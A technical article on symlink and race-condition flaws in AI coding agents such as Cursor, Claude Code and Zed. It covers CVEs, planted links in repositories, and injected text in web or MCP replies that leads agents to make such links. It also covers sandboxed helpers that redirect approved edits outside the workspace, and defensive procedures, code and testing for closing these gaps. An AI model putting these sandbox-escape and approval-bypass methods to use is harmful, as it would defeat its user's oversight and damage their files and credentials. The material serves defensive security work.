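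Cursor had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-50549. According to MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), the agent resolved a path before writing to it, but if resolution failed, it wrote to the original path without approval. An attacker could cause the failure by pointing a link at a file that didn't exist or by removing read permission from the path. The agent could then overwrite the helper program that ran Cursor's sandbox, so later commands ran without a sandbox.

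*DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes how malicious text in a web result or a reply from an MCP server could make the agent create the link itself. Ravia's team at Cato reported the flaw to Cursor in February. Cursor first rejected the report because its threat model didn't cover misuse of MCP servers, then reopened it after the team appealed. Version 3.0, released on 2 April, contained the fix.

Wiz lists the same CVE number for its own finding, but MITRE's record describes a write without approval. In Wiz's test, the user accepted an edit that named the link.

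The companion flaw, CVE-2026-50548, let the agent write outside the workspace without using a link. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail*, Cursor's sandbox let each command write to its working directory, and the agent could set that directory to a sensitive location outside the workspace. An agent program that handles every link correctly can still have this flaw, so it has to set the sandbox's limits without relying on values from the model.

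For both link flaws, the developers had to handle files that don't exist yet, because agents often create new ones. A missing file and a link to a missing file can produce the same error, but creating a file at the requested path is safe only if no link is there. Opening the file with O_CREAT and O_EXCL, relative to a descriptor for its parent directory, creates it if it is missing and fails if its name is already a link.

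### Reads and deny rules

A link can also make an agent disclose a file. Wiz placed a link called config.json in a workspace, pointing to a file of fake Amazon credentials. When Wiz asked Augment about keys in the project, Augment read the file and showed its contents in the chat, without asking for permission. Once a secret is in the conversation, the agent may also copy it into a project file or a command.

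Users can try to prevent this with deny rules, which list files the agent must not open. According to GCVE, a vulnerability database, Claude Code versions before 1.0.120 didn't account for symlinks when checking these rules, so the agent could read a denied file through a link. Anthropic fixed that flaw, CVE-2025-59829, in 2025. GCVE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) records another bypass of the same rules, CVE-2026-25724, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.7.

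The code editor Zed had a broader gap. According to GitHub's advisory, its agent tools checked whether the requested path was in the project but never resolved links. Even in Zed's restricted mode, which is for projects the user doesn't trust, the agent could read files outside the project through links.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code checks its permission rules against both the requested path and the real path it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both paths match it, while a deny rule applies if either does. Suppose a developer allows reads in the project and denies them in ~/.ssh, and the project contains a symlink to a private key in ~/.ssh. The allow rule doesn't apply, because the key is outside the project, and the deny rule blocks the read.

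A hard link passes this test because it has no other path to resolve. The agent program can compare the opened file's device and inode numbers with those of each denied file. This is practical for a short list of files but harder for a rule that covers a whole directory tree.

### The dispute over responsibility

Anthropic answered Wiz's report in February 2026 with "This falls outside our current threat model." It argued that a malicious link in the directory was not a vulnerability in Claude Code, because the user had confirmed that they trusted the directory when they first started Claude Code there and had then approved the edit.

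Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. If the prompt names project_settings.json and the edit changes the list of SSH keys, the user hasn't agreed to that change. Wiz called such consent "formally present but substantively empty", though it said it didn't have the definitive answer. It pointed out that Amazon, Google and Cursor had treated the behaviour as a flaw and fixed it.

Other companies have used Anthropic's argument. Adversa AI says that OpenAI closed the SymJack report because the user had approved the copy command, and that Google described the attack as users attacking themselves. Google's answers can differ between reports, though, as it had fixed the link problem in Antigravity a few days before Adversa AI published its study.

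Trusting a project does give its author considerable power. If Dev runs the project's build script without a sandbox, the script can change Dev's SSH keys directly, and an accurate edit prompt won't prevent it. Anthropic's first point is therefore reasonable where trust in a directory includes running its code. But it doesn't explain why the agent asks about individual edits. Wiz has the stronger argument about the approval itself, because a prompt is useful only if the user may not want some edits in a trusted directory, and the user can't recognize those edits if the prompt names the wrong file.

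Anthropic and Wiz also disagree about the dates. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that version 2.1.32 of Claude Code had added a symlink warning to the edit prompt on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Kovacs also reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic had added its mitigations before the report. Yet Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 in its table of affected products. The warning may not have appeared in the case Wiz tested, but neither company explains the discrepancy.

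Adversa AI found no warning in version 2.1.128 when a shell command copied a file over the project's configuration. Anthropic's date is consistent with this finding because it refers to the prompt for file tools. Anthropic also rejected Adversa AI's report, but the next version, 2.1.129, added some warnings to the prompt for shell commands.

### Asking for approval

These cases suggest the following procedure for a file tool:

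1. Check the requested path against the deny rules. If one matches, stop without asking the user.
2. Open the file and keep the descriptor. For a new file, open its parent directory instead. If this fails, stop.
3. Get the real path of the opened object from the operating system. Check it against the deny rules, and apply an allow rule only if it matches both paths.
4. Compare the real path with the real path of the workspace, one component at a time.
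5. If the real path is outside the workspace, make a separate request that shows it. Do the same for files inside the workspace that control the agent or run automatically.
6. Wait for the user's answer before changing anything.
7. After approval, use the descriptor from step 2.

The same steps apply to reads, but the tool can skip the prompt if an allow rule covers both paths. Deletions and renames act on a directory entry, so the tool should open the parent directory and leave the final component unresolved. Otherwise the prompt might show a file in Dev's home directory as the deletion target when the agent will only remove a link to it.

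Zed's fix, which Brandt describes in *agent*, includes much of this. If a link leads outside the project, Zed shows a special prompt with the real target. This prompt replaces the ordinary one, so the user answers only once. A deny rule still blocks the operation without asking. The fix covers tools that read, edit, copy, move and delete files, and tools that create and list directories.

Zed's prompt offers only "Yes" and "No", and the answer applies once. If the user could permanently approve the link's name, someone could later point the link at another file, and the old approval would cover it. A permanent approval would have to apply to the real path.

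The real path must also be easy to see. Adversa AI found that version 2.1.129 of Claude Code mentioned the .ssh directory only in a secondary option that offered permanent access to it, so a user who chose the plain "Yes" could miss the directory's name. Copilot CLI warned about links that pointed outside the project but didn't show their targets.

Zed also uses separate requests for its sandbox. By default, commands can't write outside the project, and if an agent asks for more access, the user sees which privilege it wants and why. The stated reason can be useful, but malicious text in the repository may have influenced it, so the program should show the real path even when the reason is convincing.

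Claude Code now avoids some of these prompts by refusing an edit if the final component of the path is a symlink. According to Anthropic, the file tool tells the model to use the target's path instead, so any later request names the target. If a link earlier in the path leads outside the working directories, Claude Code's accept-edits mode doesn't approve the edit automatically, and the prompt shows the real path. Claude Code refuses the operation if it can't resolve the path. The bypassPermissions mode skips permission prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments.

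Shell commands are harder to check because a command's text may not show which files it will open. Claude Code applies its file rules to some commands it recognizes, such as cat and sed, and to redirections such as "> file". It can't do this for a Python script that opens files itself. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for that case because the operating system then enforces the limits regardless of the command's text.

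Each interface needs the same protection. Adversa AI found no link warning in Cursor's command-line agent in May 2026, after Cursor had released its fix for the desktop editor. In November, a researcher said that Claude Code's extension for the editor VS Code still hid the link's target in version 2.1.322 (송태섭, 2026, *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*). The researcher also said that Anthropic had strengthened only the command-line version and had closed the report as informative.

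### Why an accurate prompt can still leave a race

Showing the real path protects against a planted link only if nobody can change the path before the write. Suppose a sandboxed build script is still running while Dev reads the prompt:

| Step | File tool (runs as Dev, outside the sandbox) | Build script (runs in the sandbox) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolves config/app.json and finds an ordinary file in the workspace. | |
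| 2 | Shows the real path and waits for Dev's answer. | |
| 3 | | Replaces app.json with a symlink to Dev's shell startup file. |
| 4 | Receives Dev's approval and opens config/app.json by name. The kernel follows the new link. | |
| 5 | Writes the approved edit to the startup file. | |

The prompt was correct when it appeared, but the file tool looked up the name again after Dev had answered. The race window includes all the time Dev spent reading. If that takes five seconds, the window is well over 100,000 times as long as the typical one in runc.

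Writing to the real path instead of the name the agent requested doesn't prevent this race. In the example, both lead to the same place in step 1, and the script can replace that entry or any directory above it in the workspace. A target outside the workspace is less exposed because the sandbox stops the script from changing its path. The race therefore mainly affects edits inside the workspace, which look safest to the user.

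The tool could resolve the path again just before writing, but a shorter race remains if it then opens the file by name. A Claude Code flaw involving a parent directory was a race of this kind. Anthropic says that when its tools open an approved file, they now confirm that the path still leads to the approved location. This check closes the race only if it examines the object the tool has opened and will use.

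On Linux, a file tool can keep the same object from the prompt to the write. This C function opens an existing file for editing:

```c
int open_for_edit(int workspace, const char *requested)
{
    int fd = openat(workspace, requested, O_PATH | O_CLOEXEC);
    if (fd < 0)
        return -1;

    struct stat st;
    char link[32], real[PATH_MAX];
    snprintf(link, sizeof(link), "/proc/self/fd/%d", fd);
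    ssize_t n = readlink(link, real, sizeof(real) - 1);

    int out = -1;
    if (n > 0 && n < (ssize_t)sizeof(real) - 1 &&
        fstat(fd, &st) == 0 && S_ISREG(st.st_mode)) {
        real[n] = '\0';
        if (!denied(requested, real) && approved(requested, real))
            out = open(link, O_WRONLY | O_CLOEXEC);
    }
    close(fd);
    return out;
}
```

The first call follows any links and returns an O_PATH descriptor for the target. The kernel then supplies the target's path through /proc. The helper denied() checks both paths against the deny rules, and approved() applies the allow rules and asks the user if necessary. The last open() reopens the same object through its descriptor.

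O_PATH doesn't require read permission on the file, so removing that permission doesn't make the first call fail. If the call fails for another reason, the function stops instead of falling back to the requested name, which avoids the mistake in Cursor.

The function doesn't detect hard links. If the build script has made app.json a hard link to another of Dev's files, /proc gives the name in the workspace, and the edit changes the other file too. The tool can avoid this by writing the new version in a private staging directory and moving it into place over app.json, using a descriptor for the parent directory that it opened before the prompt.

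Another process can also change the file's contents while Dev reads the proposed edit. The descriptor still refers to the right file, but the edit may no longer make sense. The tool should compare the current contents with the version it showed Dev, and ask again if they differ.

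## Stopping sandboxed programs and subagents from redirecting a trusted write

When a file tool edits an existing file, it can hold a descriptor for that file from the check to the write. A new file has no descriptor to hold, and the tool may have to create several directories first. A race in Claude Code during that step let a program confined to the workspace make the file tool overwrite a file elsewhere.

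### The parent-directory race in Claude Code

Jha, in *Breaking the Workspace Boundary*, describes a flaw that the security company CodeAnt AI found in Claude Code 2.1.217 on macOS and reported to Anthropic on 22 July 2026. Two parts of the product had different authority over the same files:

- **Shell commands** and the processes they started ran inside Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. They could write in the workspace but not to the user's other files.
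- **The Edit tool** ran in Claude Code's own process, outside the sandbox, with all the user's rights. Permission rules decided which files it could change. In accept-edits mode, they approved edits inside the workspace without asking.

In this attack, a developer opens a malicious repository and asks Claude to run the tests and fix whatever fails. The test command starts a helper program in the background, then fails with a message about a missing file at a particular path. Claude creates the file with the Edit tool.

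The path passes through a directory called "signal". The repository also has a symlink called "armed", which leads to the root of the file system.

| Step | Edit tool (outside the sandbox) | Helper (inside the sandbox) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Waits for a new directory to appear below "signal". |
| 2 | Resolves the path for the permission check. It is inside the workspace, so Claude Code allows the edit. | |
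| 3 | Resolves the path again and compares the results. Nothing has changed. | |
| 4 | Starts creating the missing directories on the path. | |
| 5 | | Sees the first new directory and exchanges "signal" and "armed" in one step. |
| 6 | Creates a temporary file and renames it over the target, using the original path. The kernel follows the link at "signal", so the rename replaces a file outside the workspace. | |

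The check in step 3 would have caught an exchange made before it, but the tool resolved the path again in step 6 and didn't compare the result with anything. Checking after step 4 instead would only have shortened the race window, because the tool would still have had to resolve the path again to write the file.

The order of the steps also helped the attacker. The tool created directories only after the last check, so the helper could tell from a new directory that the check was over instead of guessing the timing. Borisov and colleagues had used the access time of a symlink in a similar way.

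Edit refused to follow a symlink in the final component of a path, but the helper replaced a directory earlier in the path. Browser agents have the same gap between check and action. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found such races across ten open-source agents. Its remedy was to check the page just before each action, which shortened the gap without closing it.

### What the tests showed

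CodeAnt compared five cases, using harmless test files as targets:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Edit tries to change a file outside the workspace directly | Claude Code refuses |
| The helper tries to write to the outside file directly | macOS refuses with the error EPERM |
| Edit uses the attack path, but the helper makes no exchange | Only a file in the workspace changes |
| The helper exchanges the two names during the edit | The outside file changes, and Claude Code records no permission denials |
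| The target is source code in another project, and a development tool is watching it | The tool runs the changed code outside the sandbox |

The permission rules and the sandbox each blocked a direct attempt. The path by itself did no harm in the third case, so the exchange must have caused the overwrite in the fourth.

The overwrite and the attack on the watched project both succeeded in three consecutive runs. The researchers used a scripted local model in place of Claude, so the runs demonstrate the flaw in the Edit tool but don't measure how often Claude would follow the failed test's message. Anthropic asked how a repository could realistically trigger the race, and CodeAnt supplied the test-and-repair workflow the same day. Anthropic then confirmed the behaviour and rated the flaw high severity, at 7.7 out of 10.

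According to Jha, the attacker could replace only files that the user could write to. To run code, the attacker also needed another program to load the replaced file, such as a development server that reloads changed files. The Write tool performed its checks and writes in the same order, but CodeAnt did not attack it. The tests covered only macOS, although Claude Code's file tools run outside the sandbox on Linux too.

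When Jha's account appeared, Anthropic had not publicly confirmed a fix. A flaw matching CodeAnt's finding later received the number CVE-2026-88968. According to a post by rulestack (2026) on the developer site DEV Community, it affects versions below 2.1.251, so Mac users need at least that version.

Jha advises users to approve each edit individually when working with untrusted code. This lets the user refuse an edit, but the prompt would show a path inside the workspace, as GhostApproval's prompts did. In this case, the path would even be correct when the prompt appeared.

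On 30 October 2026, Anthropic added a setting called blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories, which stops the file tools from writing outside the working directory in every permission mode. With it on, a user cannot approve such a write by mistake. The setting does not replace the update, because a check made only before the write would have accepted CodeAnt's path.

### The proposed repair

Jha proposes fixing this with the openat()-style walk, keeping every descriptor open until the write is complete. The tool creates missing directories, the temporary file and the final name relative to directories it has already checked. If it has to reopen a component later, it compares the device and inode numbers with the earlier ones. Jha recommends using the same code for every file tool that runs outside the sandbox.

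With this fix, a swap can make the edit fail but can't redirect it through the link. The helper could still swap in another directory after mkdirat() creates the new one and before the program opens it. But O_NOFOLLOW makes the open fail if the helper swaps in a link, and the sandbox stops the helper from moving in a directory from anywhere it can't write.

A write that stays inside the workspace can still reach files that sandboxed commands aren't allowed to change, such as the scripts in .git/hooks, which Git runs automatically. Suppose a file tool on Linux opens a path with RESOLVE_BENEATH, and the helper has replaced a directory in that path with a relative symlink to .git/hooks. The link's target is inside the workspace, so the kernel follows it, and the tool writes a script that the helper couldn't have written itself. The tool should refuse symlinks, or check the real path of the opened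 directory against the list of protected files.

### Who can write to the workspace

OpenClaw, another AI agent, had a similar race. According to CraftedSignal's *openclaw 2026.4.21*, someone could redirect a write outside the sandbox's directory by swapping in a symlink between the check and the write. The earlier Claude Code flaw, in which a sandboxed process created a link that the main process followed, did not require a race. NIST lists that flaw under CWE-61, the class for following Unix symlinks.

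All three flaws depend on a confined program and a less confined one using the same directory tree. This is still Claude Code's normal arrangement when a user turns on its sandbox, according to Anthropic:

| Program | Where it can write by default |
|---|---|
| Sandboxed shell commands | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added, except for protected files |
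| Built-in file tools | Wherever the permission rules allow |
| Hooks, local MCP servers and language servers | Wherever the user can |
| Shell commands that run outside the sandbox | Wherever the user can |

Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points. CodeBuddy's *bash sandboxing* describes a similar shell sandbox in CodeBuddy Code, another coding agent. Commands in that sandbox can write to the working directory.

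These programs also exchange files through the workspace. Sandboxed and unsandboxed commands have different temporary directories, so Anthropic recommends passing temporary files through the working directory. An unsandboxed program that reads such a file has to treat both its path and contents as untrusted.

A sandboxed program can gain authority without using a link if a program outside the sandbox reads what it wrote. In Anthropic's example, a user lets docker compose commands run outside the sandbox. Docker Compose starts containers according to a file in the workspace, which Claude can write before running the command. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on research into this wider problem by the security company Pillar.

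### An orchestrator and its subagents

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. Suppose the subagents' commands run in sandboxes while the orchestrator's file tool has all of Dev's rights. If they share a directory tree, any subagent can interfere with what the orchestrator does there:

| What the orchestrator does | What a subagent can change first | Possible result |
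|---|---|---|
| Reads a report to summarize it | Replaces the report with a link to a private file | The private text enters the conversation |
| Edits a file | Replaces a parent directory with a link | The edit changes a file in another project |
| Copies results to another place | Puts a link in the results | The copy includes a file from outside the tree |
| Deletes a temporary directory | Replaces a subdirectory with a link during the deletion | The orchestrator deletes Dev's other files |
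| Runs a build script outside the sandbox | Edits the script | The subagent's commands run with Dev's rights |

The orchestrator may perform these operations long after a subagent has reported that it has finished. A program that the subagent started can still be running then, like the helper in CodeAnt's attack.

The orchestrator and subagents usually run under the same user ID, which makes most of the earlier protections useless between them:

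- **File permissions.** Dev owns every file, so the kernel's ordinary checks give every process the same access. A private directory with mode 0700 is open to all of them.
- **The sticky bit.** It lets a file's owner rename or delete the file, and every subagent runs as the owner.
- **Kernel link settings.** protected_symlinks makes an exception when the link's owner matches the process's user.
- **Ownership checks.** If fstat() reports that Dev owns a file, this doesn't show which agent created it or whether a subagent was allowed to change it.
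- **Switching identity.** A trusted process can't reduce its rights by becoming Dev if it already runs as Dev.

The sandbox is then the only barrier between a subagent and Dev's other files, so a staging directory is private only if it lies outside every area where a sandbox permits writing. Giving each subagent its own user ID would restore the ordinary permission checks, but the orchestrator would still need a safe way to use files from a tree that another user can change.

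### Running the file tool inside the sandbox

The file tool can run inside the same sandbox as the commands. Edit would then have no extra permissions for the helper to exploit. Seatbelt checks the resolved path, so a write redirected outside the workspace would fail, just as the helper's own write did.

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes several ways to run the whole Claude Code process inside one boundary. One is Anthropic's sandbox runtime, still a beta, which confines everything Claude Code starts, including its file tools, MCP servers and hooks, with Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic rates the set-up effort as low for the runtime, medium or high for a container, and high for a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. Anthropic also runs Claude Code in virtual machines on its own servers.

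The drawback is that the file tool can no longer make an approved change outside the sandbox. The user has to add each extra location to the sandbox's settings, and every command in the sandbox can then write there too.

The boundary can also have gaps. Claude Code needs to write to its own configuration directory, so the user has to grant the runtime access to it. Anthropic warns that a session could use this access to add hooks or MCP servers that run without a sandbox the next time Claude Code starts. The runtime automatically blocks some of the files involved, but the user has to deny access to the rest. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of blocked files at launch, so it doesn't protect a repository that the session clones later.

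A shared sandbox doesn't protect the subagents from each other. A subagent can still redirect an edit from one file in the workspace to another, or change a script that Dev later runs outside the sandbox.

### Writing through one broker

A broker is a small program that makes every change to the project on behalf of the other agents. It opens the project directory at startup, keeps the descriptor, and accepts requests that contain a relative path and the new contents. It then follows Jha's procedure.

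The broker has Dev's authority and acts on requests from subagents, so it could become a confused deputy itself. To avoid this, it can hold a separate directory descriptor for each subagent and resolve that subagent's paths only below that directory. If the docs subagent may change only the "docs" directory, the broker serves its requests with a descriptor for "docs", never one for the whole project. The descriptor then works like one of Hardy's capabilities.

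The broker is safest when the subagents' sandboxes can read the project but can't write to it, because nothing can then change the path during a write. But compilers, tests and package managers write files directly instead of going through the broker, so they need a separate output directory. If they keep write access to the project, the broker has to use its descriptors for every operation, including deletions and mode changes, because even one call that uses a full path brings the race back.

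The broker protects only its own operations, so Dev's editor or a development server may still follow a link that a subagent put in the tree.

### Giving each subagent its own tree

If each subagent works in its own directory tree, it can't replace a name that another agent is about to use. The orchestrator collects the results only after the tree has stopped changing.

A linked Git worktree is an additional working directory for an existing repository. Two subagents can use separate worktrees to work on different branches at once, but they still share the repository's .git directory. When Claude Code's sandbox runs in a linked worktree, it lets commands write to that shared directory so that git commit works, though it still protects the hooks and configuration there. Claude Code also had a flaw, CVE-2026-55607, in which its handling of worktrees and symlinks could allow writes outside the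 sandbox. GitLab lists version 2.1.163 as fixed.

A full clone has its own .git directory, but when Git clones from a local path, it normally saves space by hard-linking to the original's data files. A subagent that overwrites one of these files also changes it in the original repository. The --no-hardlinks option makes Git copy the files instead.

Before merging, the orchestrator has to stop every process that can write to the tree. Waiting for the subagent's final message isn't enough. On Linux, the orchestrator can start each sandbox in its own PID namespace. When the first process in the namespace ends, the kernel kills all the others in it, including any background helpers.

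Alternatively, the orchestrator can copy from a read-only snapshot, which file systems such as Btrfs and ZFS can make while the subagent keeps working. Nobody can swap names inside the snapshot. Either way, planted links remain, so the orchestrator must still copy the tree through descriptors and decide what to do with each link.

Stopping the processes makes checking the link count more useful, because a stopped subagent can't lower the count by removing a hard link after the trusted process opens the file and before it calls fstat(). The orchestrator can then refuse files with more than one link, but it may have to reinstall dependencies, because some package managers hard-link them from a shared store.

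Separate trees use more disk space, and the subagents don't see each other's changes until the merge. Two subagents may also change the same file in incompatible ways.

### Pausing other writers

The orchestrator can leave everyone in one tree and pause the subagents whenever it writes. Linux can group processes in a control group, or cgroup, and freeze the whole group. The order matters:

1. Freeze the group and wait until the kernel reports that every process in it has stopped.
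2. Resolve the path and check it.
3. Write the file.
4. Let the group continue.

If the orchestrator checks the path before freezing the group, a helper can make its exchange between the two steps. If the orchestrator asks Dev for approval, it has to keep the subagents frozen until Dev answers, or check everything again afterwards.

A pause doesn't remove links that are already there. It also doesn't stop writers outside the paused group, such as an MCP server or another session in the same project. Frequent edits mean frequent pauses, which slow the whole group down, and the orchestrator can get stuck if its write depends on a frozen process. This method suits an existing tool that can't easily switch to descriptors, but separate directory trees need fewer interruptions.

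### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | What it stops | What remains possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool in the same sandbox | Redirected writes outside the sandbox's limits | Redirected writes within those limits | Every location the tool needs must be open to the commands too |
| One broker with directory descriptors | Redirection of the broker's own operations | Attacks on other programs that use the tree | Ordinary build tools need another place to write |
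| Separate trees, merged after stopping | Exchanges during the merge, and interference between subagents | Planted links and harmful contents | Disk space, delays and merge conflicts |
| Pausing other writers | Exchanges by the paused processes during a write | Planted links and writers outside the group | Delays at every trusted write |

These arrangements can be combined. Giving subagents separate trees and having a broker merge their changes protects the project from the subagents, and running the broker in a sandbox limits the damage if the broker contains a mistake.

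### An example with two subagents

Dev asks an orchestrator to upgrade a payment library in /home/dev/shop and to update the setup guide. The orchestrator gives the upgrade to a test subagent and the guide to a docs subagent. Both run commands in sandboxes that allow writes anywhere in /home/dev/shop. The orchestrator's file tool runs outside the sandboxes, with Dev's permissions.

The new version of the library is malicious. Its tests start a helper that keeps running after the test subagent has reported success:

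| Step | Orchestrator (outside the sandboxes) | Helper (in the test subagent's sandbox) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the new text for docs/guide/setup.md from the docs subagent. | |
| 2 | Resolves the path and finds that it is inside the project. | |
| 3 | | Exchanges "guide" with a symlink to /home/dev/website/guide. |
| 4 | Writes the file by name and overwrites setup.md in Dev's website project. | |

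The docs subagent followed its instructions, but its text still damaged another project. The attack came from the other subagent, so checking the docs subagent's work more carefully wouldn't have helped.

In a safer arrangement, each subagent has its own tree:

| Directory | Test subagent | Docs subagent | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| /home/dev/shop | Can't write | Can't write | Writes through a broker |
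| /home/dev/agents/tests | Can write | Can't write | Reads after the subagent stops |
| /home/dev/agents/docs | Can't write | Can write | Reads after the subagent stops |
| /home/dev/staging | Can't write | Can't write | Prepares the merge |

Neither subagent can write to /home/dev/agents itself, so neither can replace the top directory of its own tree. The staging directory is on the same mounted file system as the project, so the broker can rename files from one to the other. The work then proceeds as follows:

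1. The orchestrator clones the project into both trees with --no-hardlinks and records the starting version. It opens both trees and keeps the descriptors.
2. It starts each subagent's sandbox in a separate PID namespace.
3. When the test subagent reports success, the orchestrator ends its sandbox and waits for all its processes to exit. This kills the helper.
4. The orchestrator walks the tree from its descriptor and copies the changed files to the staging directory. It stops if it finds a new symlink, a file with more than one link, or anything other than a regular file or directory.
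5. It shows Dev the staged changes. The subagents can't alter these files while Dev reads them.
6. After Dev approves, the broker checks that each file in the project still matches the starting version. It opens the parent directory one component at a time and moves the new file into place with renameat().
7. The orchestrator does the same for the docs subagent. If both subagents changed a file, it prepares a combined version in the staging directory and asks Dev again.
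8. It deletes both trees with the descriptor-based procedure.

In step 4, the orchestrator compares the files itself instead of running Git in the subagent's tree, because a repository's configuration can name programs for Git to start. Outside the sandbox, those programs would run with Dev's rights.

If the helper replaces "guide" with a symlink before step 3, it changes only the test subagent's tree. The orchestrator later finds a link where the starting version had a directory and stops the merge. The docs subagent's tree still has the real directory, so its new guide can go into the project.

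The merge replaces one file at a time, so a program watching /home/dev/shop may briefly see a mixture of old and new files. Dev can avoid this by stopping such programs during the merge.

Dev may also approve the malicious library without noticing what it does. If a development server outside the sandbox then loads it from /home/dev/shop, the library runs with Dev's rights. The server therefore needs its own sandbox, with access only to the files and network services the project uses.

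## Testing that a race is closed

After repairing a race, a developer can run the old attack again. If the attack succeeds, the repair has failed. If it fails, either the repair works or the attacker lost the race, and the two outcomes can look the same.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Suppose each attack on a vulnerable program succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent. The probability that all of M attempts miss, even though the program is still vulnerable, is

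(1 − q)ᴹ

If each attack on an open race succeeds with probability q = 0.3, about the rate for runc with one container, the probability that ten attacks in a row fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Ten failures are therefore fairly good evidence that the race is closed. With q = 0.001, the lowest rate for crun, the probability that even 1,000 attacks in a row fail is 37%.

For 95% confidence, a vulnerable program should pass the test no more than 5% of the time. If each attack on a vulnerable program has probability q of succeeding, this requires ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) failed attacks, rounded up, which is close to 3/q when q is small.

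| Win rate q | Failed attacks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

The developer has to know q to use this table, but crun's rate varied widely even between identical machines. A developer who measured its highest rate, 1.6%, would stop after 186 misses. If the true rate during the test was 0.1%, there would be an 83% chance that all 186 attempts on a vulnerable version missed.

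The repair can also lower q, the attack's win rate, without closing the race. For example, adding another check just before the use shortens the race window, so the old attack wins less often. The test then needs more attempts than a calculation from the old win rate would give.

An error message doesn't prove that the race is fixed, because the vulnerable version of runc also rejects some swapped paths. In trials with 19 containers, Naeem and Henry saw these rejections in 56 of 100 launches of the vulnerable version and in all 50 launches of the repaired one.

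### Stopping the program just before the use

Chronos, the test tool that Naeem and Henry described in November 2026, takes the timing out of the test. It uses seccomp, a Linux feature that can stop a process as it enters a chosen system call and let another process decide when it continues. For the runc flaw CVE-2021-30465, a test runs like this:

1. runc checks the directory where it will mount a volume, then calls mount().
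2. Chronos stops the call before the kernel looks up the path. It records the device, inode and type of the object at that path.
3. A helper program exchanges the directory with a symlink to a canary, a directory that Chronos has created so that it can detect a redirected operation. Root owns the canary, and the attacker can't change it.
4. Chronos confirms that the exchange is complete and lets runc continue.
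5. The kernel looks up the path and mounts the volume.
6. Chronos compares the list of mounts with an earlier copy to see which directory the new mount covers.

The helper has only the attacker's permissions. In the runc test, it runs as an ordinary user who can write to the shared directory. Chronos uses root privileges to start, stop and observe runc, but never to make the exchange, because root could make changes that no real attacker could. Chronos checks the helper's identity and privileges before the exchange.

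The repaired runc passes mount() a path that refers to a descriptor. Chronos finds the directory behind the descriptor and exchanges that directory's name, so the repaired version faces the same attack as the vulnerable one.

To test another program, a developer writes a specification that names the program, the call to stop and the attacker's change, with scripts to set up the files. The specifications for Naeem and Henry's four main cases are 6 to 11 lines long.

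### What each verdict requires

Chronos gives one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable | The call acted on the object that the attacker put there, or the result broke a rule in the specification. |
| Fixed | The exchange succeeded but the call still acted on the original object. Alternatively, the program refused with the repair's own error message, finished without making the dangerous call, or met a rule in the specification. |
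| Indeterminate | Anything else, such as a call that Chronos failed to stop, an exchange that didn't finish in time, or contradictory observations. |

Tests for some flaws need a rule for what counts as vulnerable, because the object alone doesn't show whether the race is closed. In CVE-2025-31133, runc tries to hide /proc/kcore, which exposes the kernel's memory, by mounting /dev/null over it. If an attacker moves /dev/null away just before the mount, runc leaves /proc/kcore exposed without reporting an error. The specification for this flaw therefore treats an exposed /proc/kcore as a sign of vulnerability.

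A program is still vulnerable if it acts on the wrong object before it detects the mistake and stops, because stopping can't undo damage such as emptying the wrong file.

A verdict of "fixed" needs positive evidence because a test can go wrong in ways that look like a repair. Naeem and Henry compared Chronos with two simpler checkers that tested only whether the attack had taken effect. Both labelled the vulnerable version of runc as fixed in 800 trials where the exchange had come too late. In some of these trials, the test had stopped runc only after the mount, and in others it had released runc before the helper finished. The exchange typically took 0.7 milliseconds, so pausing the call for 0.1 milliseconds or less was always too short for the helper to finish.

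Chronos labelled none of those 800 trials as fixed. It checks whether the exchange happened before the use, and gives an indeterminate verdict if it didn't.

### Results

For CVE-2021-30465, Chronos gave the right verdict in all 100 runs of the vulnerable version and all 50 runs of the repaired one.

Naeem and Henry also tested whether Chronos would detect a broken repair. They undid the repairs of three runc flaws in 13 ways, including versions that printed the repair's error message without refusing anything. In eight of the 13, the flaw was still at the call that Chronos stopped, and all 160 runs gave the verdict "vulnerable". In the other five, the flaw had moved to a different call, and all 100 runs were indeterminate; none gave the verdict "fixed".

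Chronos can also serve as the test for Git's bisect command, which uses binary search to find the change that introduced or repaired a flaw. Bisect tests a version halfway through the history, discards one half and repeats. One wrong result sends the search into the wrong half, so an attack that sometimes misses is a poor test. With Chronos, all 27 searches found the change identified in the projects' records.

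The saving was greatest for races that an attacker rarely wins:

| Flaw | Changes to search | Typical number of ordinary attacks | Chronos runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc, CVE-2021-30465 | 19 | 36 or 165, depending on the search method | 6 |
| runc, CVE-2025-31133 | 32 | 475 or 398 | 7 |
| crun, same attack as CVE-2021-30465 | 67 | More than 27,000, usually with a wrong answer | 16 |

On crun, only one of the ten long searches with ordinary attacks found the right change, after 39,159 launches.

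A held test is also fast enough to run after every code change. Chronos gave the correct result in all 120 runs on 30 of GitHub's standard test machines, and a typical run took less than half a second.

### What a held test can't show

Chronos only tests for races that someone has already described. It can report "fixed" for a program that is safe at the specified call but vulnerable at another, so the verdict applies only to that call in the configuration tested. For example, Chronos labelled version 1.17.4 of NVIDIA's container tool as fixed because that version no longer made the dangerous mount by default. A later option restored the mount, and version 1.18.0 was vulnerable with the option on.

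The verdict also assumes that the program reaches the call the same way every time. A program that sometimes uses a descriptor and sometimes a path could pass in one run and be vulnerable in the next.

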